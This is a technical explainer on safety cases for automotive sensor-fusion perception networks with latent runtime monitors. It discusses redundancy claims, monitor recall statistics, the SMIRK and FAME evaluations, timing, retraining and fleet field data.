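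A manufacturer can therefore use a latent monitor without violating any of these standards, but can't claim that a standard endorses it. How well the monitor must perform depends on how much of the safety argument relies on it. If the monitor is supposed to catch pedestrians that the perception network misses, the team has to derive a recall target from the vehicle's acceptable risk and show that the monitor meets it throughout the ODD. A monitor that only selects recordings for later analysis needs far less evidence, because no one's safety on that drive depends on its alarms.

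## Building the safety case for a monitored fusion network

No standard specifies how well a latent monitor must perform, so the manufacturer has to argue why the monitored network is safe enough. Claiming that a network with several sensors already contains its own backup is an appealing shortcut.

### Sensor branches as redundant channels

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose a network with a separate encoder $E_i$ for each type of sensor. All encoders write into one shared latent space $\mathcal{Z}$, and decoders $D_j$ turn its contents into boxes, maps or driving commands:

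$$E_i: \mathcal{X}_i \to \mathcal{Z}, \qquad D_j: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{Y}_j$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_i$ is the data from sensor type $i$ and $\mathcal{Y}_j$ is the output for task $j$. They compare the encoders to the redundant subsystems of ASIL decomposition, and they compare the attention that merges the features to the voting unit that settles disagreements between redundant computers. If one sensor fails, the others still supply features, and the car keeps a reduced but usable view of the road.

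The argument is strongest for faults that start in a sensor. A camera and a LiDAR measure different things with different hardware, so mud on the camera lens leaves the LiDAR features intact until the branches merge. Training can also prepare the rest of the network for a missing sensor. MambaFusion kept about two-thirds of its mAP without LiDAR, which might be enough to bring a car to a safe stop. Kirchner and colleagues add the condition that the remaining sensors must carry enough information for the task.

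Separate sensor branches alone don't enable a network to tolerate the loss of a sensor. BEVFusion has separate camera and LiDAR branches, but its performance collapses without LiDAR. A team therefore has to demonstrate this tolerance for each version of the network.

The branches also share one fusion module and decoder. No sensor can compensate for a corrupted weight there, or for a decoder that never learned to draw a box around an overturned truck. ASIL decomposition requires each element to fulfil the safety requirement alone, but no branch can output a box without the fusion module and decoder. These shared components would therefore keep the original ASIL.

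The branches may share training scenes, labels, a processor and a clock before they merge. In the implementation that Kirchner and colleagues describe, the two sensors also share an encoder. The implementation projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image, fills the gaps to make a dense depth map, aligns this map with the image, and passes the combined data through a single Vision Transformer. An error in the sensors' calibration corrupts the encoder's input before any fusion inside the network.

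The comparison with voting is weaker still, because a voter follows a rule that engineers can state in advance. Suppose three channels put a pedestrian at 20, 20.5 and 60 m. A voter that takes the middle value outputs 20.5 m, and its output stays between 20 and 20.5 m however wrong the third channel becomes. Attention computes a weighted average. If it worked directly on the distances, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, it would output 44.1 m. Nothing in its design limits the weight of a faulty channel, and the faulty features help determine that weight. A system with only a camera and a LiDAR also has no majority when the two disagree.

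Kirchner and colleagues report no experiments. They leave three tasks to future work: verifying that the branches are independent, monitoring the latent fusion, and testing the system under real failures. Since these tasks make up much of the safety case, the proposal is a design goal and can't yet serve as evidence.

A team can measure how independent the branches are by giving each its own head and counting the objects both miss. If the camera branch misses 2% of pedestrians and the LiDAR branch misses 3%, independent branches would both miss 6 in 10,000. A count of 60 would mean the second branch adds far less protection than its own miss rate suggests. The team should also corrupt one sensor's data and check whether the other branch's features change. BEVFusion's features would change because its branches share data.

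### What the monitor is for

The safety case needs a monitor because the fusion network cannot verify its own outputs. The evidence required depends on what the monitor is meant to do.

| Role | Claim | Main evidence | Who must be able to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mechanism with an ASIL | It detects specified faults in time | Fault injection, code review, worst-case timing, analysis of independence | An assessor independent of the developers |
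| Measure against functional insufficiencies | It makes harmful perception errors rarer | Recall and false alarms in each condition, safety gain with the vehicle's real response | Testers who built neither the network nor the monitor, and an assessor who can repeat their tests |
| Source of field data | Its recordings reveal new hazards | Share of known errors it records, compared with a random sample | The manufacturer's safety team, with access to unflagged recordings |

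To test a safety mechanism, engineers can inject the faults it is meant to handle, such as a frozen image or a stuck bit, but they have to follow each fault through to the output, because the faults that change the input most may not be the ones that affect the output most. When Skoglund and colleagues forced single bits in the inputs of their battery network to zero, the temperature data changed most, but faults in temperature had the smallest effect on the estimated charge.

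Because a functional insufficiency involves no broken part that a test could simulate, the team has to find errors the network actually makes and count how many the monitor flags. The resulting evidence is statistical.

The requirements are least demanding when the monitor is used only to collect field data. In this shadow mode, it computes and records its score, but the vehicle does not act on its alarms. This is a sensible way to start, because the recordings can later support a claim that the monitor reduces harmful errors.

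### A simple monitor or a learned one

An assessor can check a simple monitor far more thoroughly than a learned one. A Mahalanobis score needs only a few lines of code, a stored mean and a stored matrix, so someone outside the team can recompute it and establish its longest running time. A trained error predictor may contain thousands of weights with no individual meaning, so it is hard to check for the same reason as the network it monitors. Skoglund and colleagues recommend enclosing a complex function in a simple monitor because engineers can build the simple part to a high safety level. They tested the battery network, though, and left the monitor's effectiveness to future work.

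$D^2$ is simple to compute, but the latent features it is computed from are still hard to interpret. The assessor can confirm that the code computes $D^2$ correctly, but can't tell from the code whether a high $D^2$ means a missed pedestrian. This difficulty doesn't arise with checks on quantities that have plain units, such as the offset between camera and LiDAR boxes in metres, the number of LiDAR points, and the age of an image in milliseconds.

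It therefore makes sense to assign the ASIL to such plain checks and to use the latent score, simple or learned, to address functional insufficiencies. For that purpose, a learned monitor can compete with a simple one on measured results, and TRIM ranked errors better than a nearest-neighbour score on the same features. The improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra assessment a learned monitor needs.

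### Errors the monitor cannot detect

The monitor also has to be independent of the network it checks. Suppose hazardous perception errors occur once in 10,000 hours. The monitor catches 95% of those it can see, but 10% are invisible to it because it reads the same misleading features as the rest of the network. A pedestrian whose features match those of a mailbox would be one example. With error rate $\lambda$, invisible share $b$ and recall $r$ on the visible errors, the remaining rate is

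$$R = \lambda\,[\,b + (1-b)(1-r)\,] = 10^{-4}\,[\,0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05\,] = 1.45\times10^{-5}$$

per hour, or 1.45 in 100,000 hours. Without the shared blindness it would be 0.5. Both figures assume that the vehicle's response to an alarm always prevents the harm.

| Invisible share | Recall on visible errors | Remaining errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 95% | 1.45 |
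| 10% | 99% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.98 |

Halving the share of errors that are invisible to the latent monitor helps more than perfecting its recall on the visible ones. A better threshold can't reduce that share, but a check that uses a different source of information, such as radar or a separate LiDAR detector, can. This is the practical reason to combine a latent monitor with a comparison of sensors or bounding boxes.

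### How many failures a recall claim needs

A claim of 95% recall takes 59 independent failures with none missed. For 99% recall, again with 95% confidence, the same calculation gives

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

which means 299 independent failures with none missed. If the monitor misses one, the number rises to 473, and with two misses it rises to 628.

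If hazardous errors occur once in 10,000 hours, collecting 299 of them would take about 3 million hours of driving. Teams will therefore rely on staged scenes, simulation and injected faults, which can conceal shared blindness. If every injected fault visibly disturbs the features, the monitor may flag all 299 and still miss all of the 10% of real errors that don't. A monitor with that blindness would have practically no chance of flagging all 299 errors in a random sample of real ones.

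If 270 of the 299 failures happened by day and 29 at night, the night failures alone support a recall of only 90%.

### Claims and their evidence

Safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, so not every claim needs a probability. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) observe in *CUBICS* that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system. For a monitored fusion network, the argument might consist of eight claims.

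| Subject | Claim | Evidence | A common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The team knows which perception errors can hurt someone | Hazard analysis of the vehicle | It leaves out hazards that the alarm response creates |
| Monitor requirement | Recall and false alarm limits follow from the acceptable risk | A calculation from component errors to accidents | It ignores errors invisible to the monitor |
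| Data | The test failures represent the whole ODD | Counts of independent failures for each condition | Many frames come from one event |
| Threshold | The alarm limit suits the vehicle's response | Calibration on separate drives, with the limit fixed before the final test | The team chose the limit on test frames |
| Response time | The car reacts before the hazard | Worst-case measurements on the vehicle's computer | The team measured only average times |
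| Separate execution | A failure of the network can't disable the monitor | Injected crashes, overloads and outdated data | Old features still look normal |
| Retraining | The evidence applies to the released version | Repeated tests for every release | The team reuses an old threshold |
| Field monitoring | The assumptions still hold on the road | Error rates for each situation | One average covers the whole fleet |

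### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and exists only in a simulator. When a radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so they can't trigger the brakes. The detector is now old and uses only camera images, but anyone can still inspect the safety case and its data.

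Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 items of evidence. Their safety case was large even though they restricted the ODD to a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and speeds up to 70 km/h.

| Step | SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazards | Missing a pedestrian, and braking for something else |
| Requirements | Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m, miss at most 7% within 50 m, and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m |
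| Data | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones |
| Data split | Different pedestrian figures for development, internal testing and verification |
| Thresholds | Detector confidence of 0.448, autoencoder error of 0.004 |
| Verification | Engineers from a company that took no part in developing the model |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the autoencoder corrected this. The table shows the autoencoder's side effect on the verification images within 80 m.

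| | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 missed pedestrians. Of these misses, 2,546 involve one figure, a male construction worker. The development data contained no construction workers, so the monitor flagged him as unfamiliar, as its designers intended. But an alarm in SMIRK cancels braking, which is the wrong response to an unfamiliar person on the road. Internal testing had shown only 20 added misses, on two other adult figures, and so gave little warning of this problem.

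Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but whether it meets one of them depends on which limit applies. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian goes undetected in more than one image, which allows failures in 1% of sequences. In their results, Borg and colleagues apply a 3% limit instead. The measured failure rate of 2.3% is within that limit but exceeds the written one.

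SMIRK did better when tested as a complete system. It began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. The image counts may therefore overstate the danger, although four scenarios are not much evidence either.

The autoencoder's threshold is also hard to defend. Borg and colleagues chose 0.004 because the number of validation images it rejected roughly matched the number of unfamiliar images in the set. The threshold therefore depends on how many simple shapes they included, not on the harm from a missed pedestrian or a needless stop. They also warn that simulated data limit the validity of the negative examples. Rejecting a simulated pyramid on a country road is weak evidence that the monitor would reject a real object.

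### What FAME's detection rate measures

*Taming Silent Failures* reports a 93.5% detection rate for its monitoring framework, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). FAME translates written safety rules into small programs that check a network's outputs. The rule in the experiment applies to any object that the network classifies as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead. Its confidence score must stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames until the object leaves that zone.

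The test used a YOLOv4 detector with one camera in the CARLA simulator. In 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule that the monitor was built to check. The monitor flagged 29 of those 31 runs, which gives the 93.5% figure.

Such a breach can occur without a dangerous error. In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before recovering. The run counted as a failure even though the detector never lost the pedestrian. Conversely, if the detector never classifies a pedestrian as one, that pedestrian can't trigger the rule.

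This also explains the two misses, in which the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The paper proposes a new rule that a pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". Checking this rule requires knowing that the object is a pedestrian, so the check is possible in a simulator, where the identity of every object is given, but not in a car on the road.

The sample is also small. With 29 detections in 31 runs, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 easy runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% per run. If each run lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour.

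The paper presents FAME as a concrete path to satisfying ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. Some of its work would support the claims about requirements and execution in a safety case. Each rule has explicit limits and a link to a safety goal, and the monitor needs under 1 MB of memory and less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector uses.

The detection rate can't support a compliance claim, because thirty-one simulated failures of one rule don't represent an operational design domain, and recall on a network's errors is not the diagnostic coverage that ISO 26262 uses for hardware. The paper limits its empirical results to one simulated perception system and one family of rules, and acknowledges that the monitor may miss failures that never show in the observable signals. Reading latent features might catch some of these failures, but FAME does not test this.

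### Timing and separate execution

Evidence of response time has to cover the whole chain from sensors to brakes, running on the vehicle's own computer under full load. Suppose the sensors and network take 150 ms, the monitor 10 ms, a rule requiring three consecutive alarms another 200 ms, and the brakes 300 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 m in the total of 660 ms. Monitoring adds 210 ms of this delay, almost all of it from the alarm rule.

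To show that the monitor runs separately, engineers should crash the network, overload the processor and delay the data. Outdated features are the easiest failure to overlook. If the network stops while its last good features remain in memory, the monitor will keep scoring the same normal values. Each set of features therefore needs a frame number and a time stamp, and the monitor must raise an alarm when these stop advancing.

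The monitor also needs access to the right features. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor can detect a violation only if the system exposes the relevant physical and neural state. Late in development, the software that prepares a network for a vehicle's computer often merges layers and rounds numbers, which can remove the features or shift their values. The contract with the network's supplier should specify which features the monitor receives, and engineers should set the threshold using features produced on the vehicle's computer.

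### Evidence after retraining

Research on unfamiliar inputs shows why the evidence for a monitor may no longer hold after the network is retrained. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) call a monitor that detects such inputs a supervisor. They say they were the first to place a perception supervisor within the process of ISO 21448, then a provisional document. They identified driving in surroundings unlike the training data as a major hazard, and argued that a safety requirement should call for a supervisor that restricts the network's function. But they considered supervisors too poorly understood for verification and validation to begin.

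The experiments used classifiers of small images. One supervisor for the VGG16 network flagged images whose highest class probability was low. Randomly altering the training images raised the network's accuracy from 86.1% to 91.2% and the supervisor's AUROC from 0.805 to 0.845. Also varying the learning rate raised accuracy to 92.0% but made the supervisor worse, lowering its AUROC to 0.814.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison, covering four networks and three supervisors. Among network versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, AUROC varied by as much as 10% on one set of unfamiliar images and 20% on another. Poor tuning can't fully explain the variation, because it also occurred with the class-probability supervisor, which has no settings to tune.

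Fusion networks may react differently, but these results show that equal accuracy doesn't justify reusing the old monitor's evidence for a new network. Besides refitting the monitor and resetting its threshold, the team may need new failures for the recall test, because a retrained network will probably handle some of the 299 old cases correctly, and those no longer count as failures.

### Field data for each situation

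After release, fleet data can show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. Recall can differ widely between day and night, so a single average would hide the situations where it is low.

Herd and colleagues therefore divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate estimate for each. With $r_+$ successes and $r_-$ failures in a situation, they compute the belief that the component works and the uncertainty that remains:

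$$b = \frac{r_+}{r_+ + r_- + 2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r_+ + r_- + 2}$$

The uncertainty $u$ is still 0.4 after three observations and falls to 0.02 after 98. If the car is only 70% certain that it is raining, an observation counts as 0.7 towards the rain estimate and 0.3 towards the dry one. A manufacturer can then exclude a situation from the operational design domain (ODD) when its estimate is too low or its uncertainty stays high.

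The method assumes that outcomes within a situation are interchangeable and have about the same chance of failure. Successive frames of one street break this assumption, so a manufacturer should count separate events. Identifying failures also requires labels or a better reference sensor.

Herd and colleagues evaluate the method on one camera detector and leave combining several components to future work. A monitored fusion network requires the method to cover the network and the monitor together, because rain at night may raise both the network's error rate and the share of errors that the monitor can't detect.
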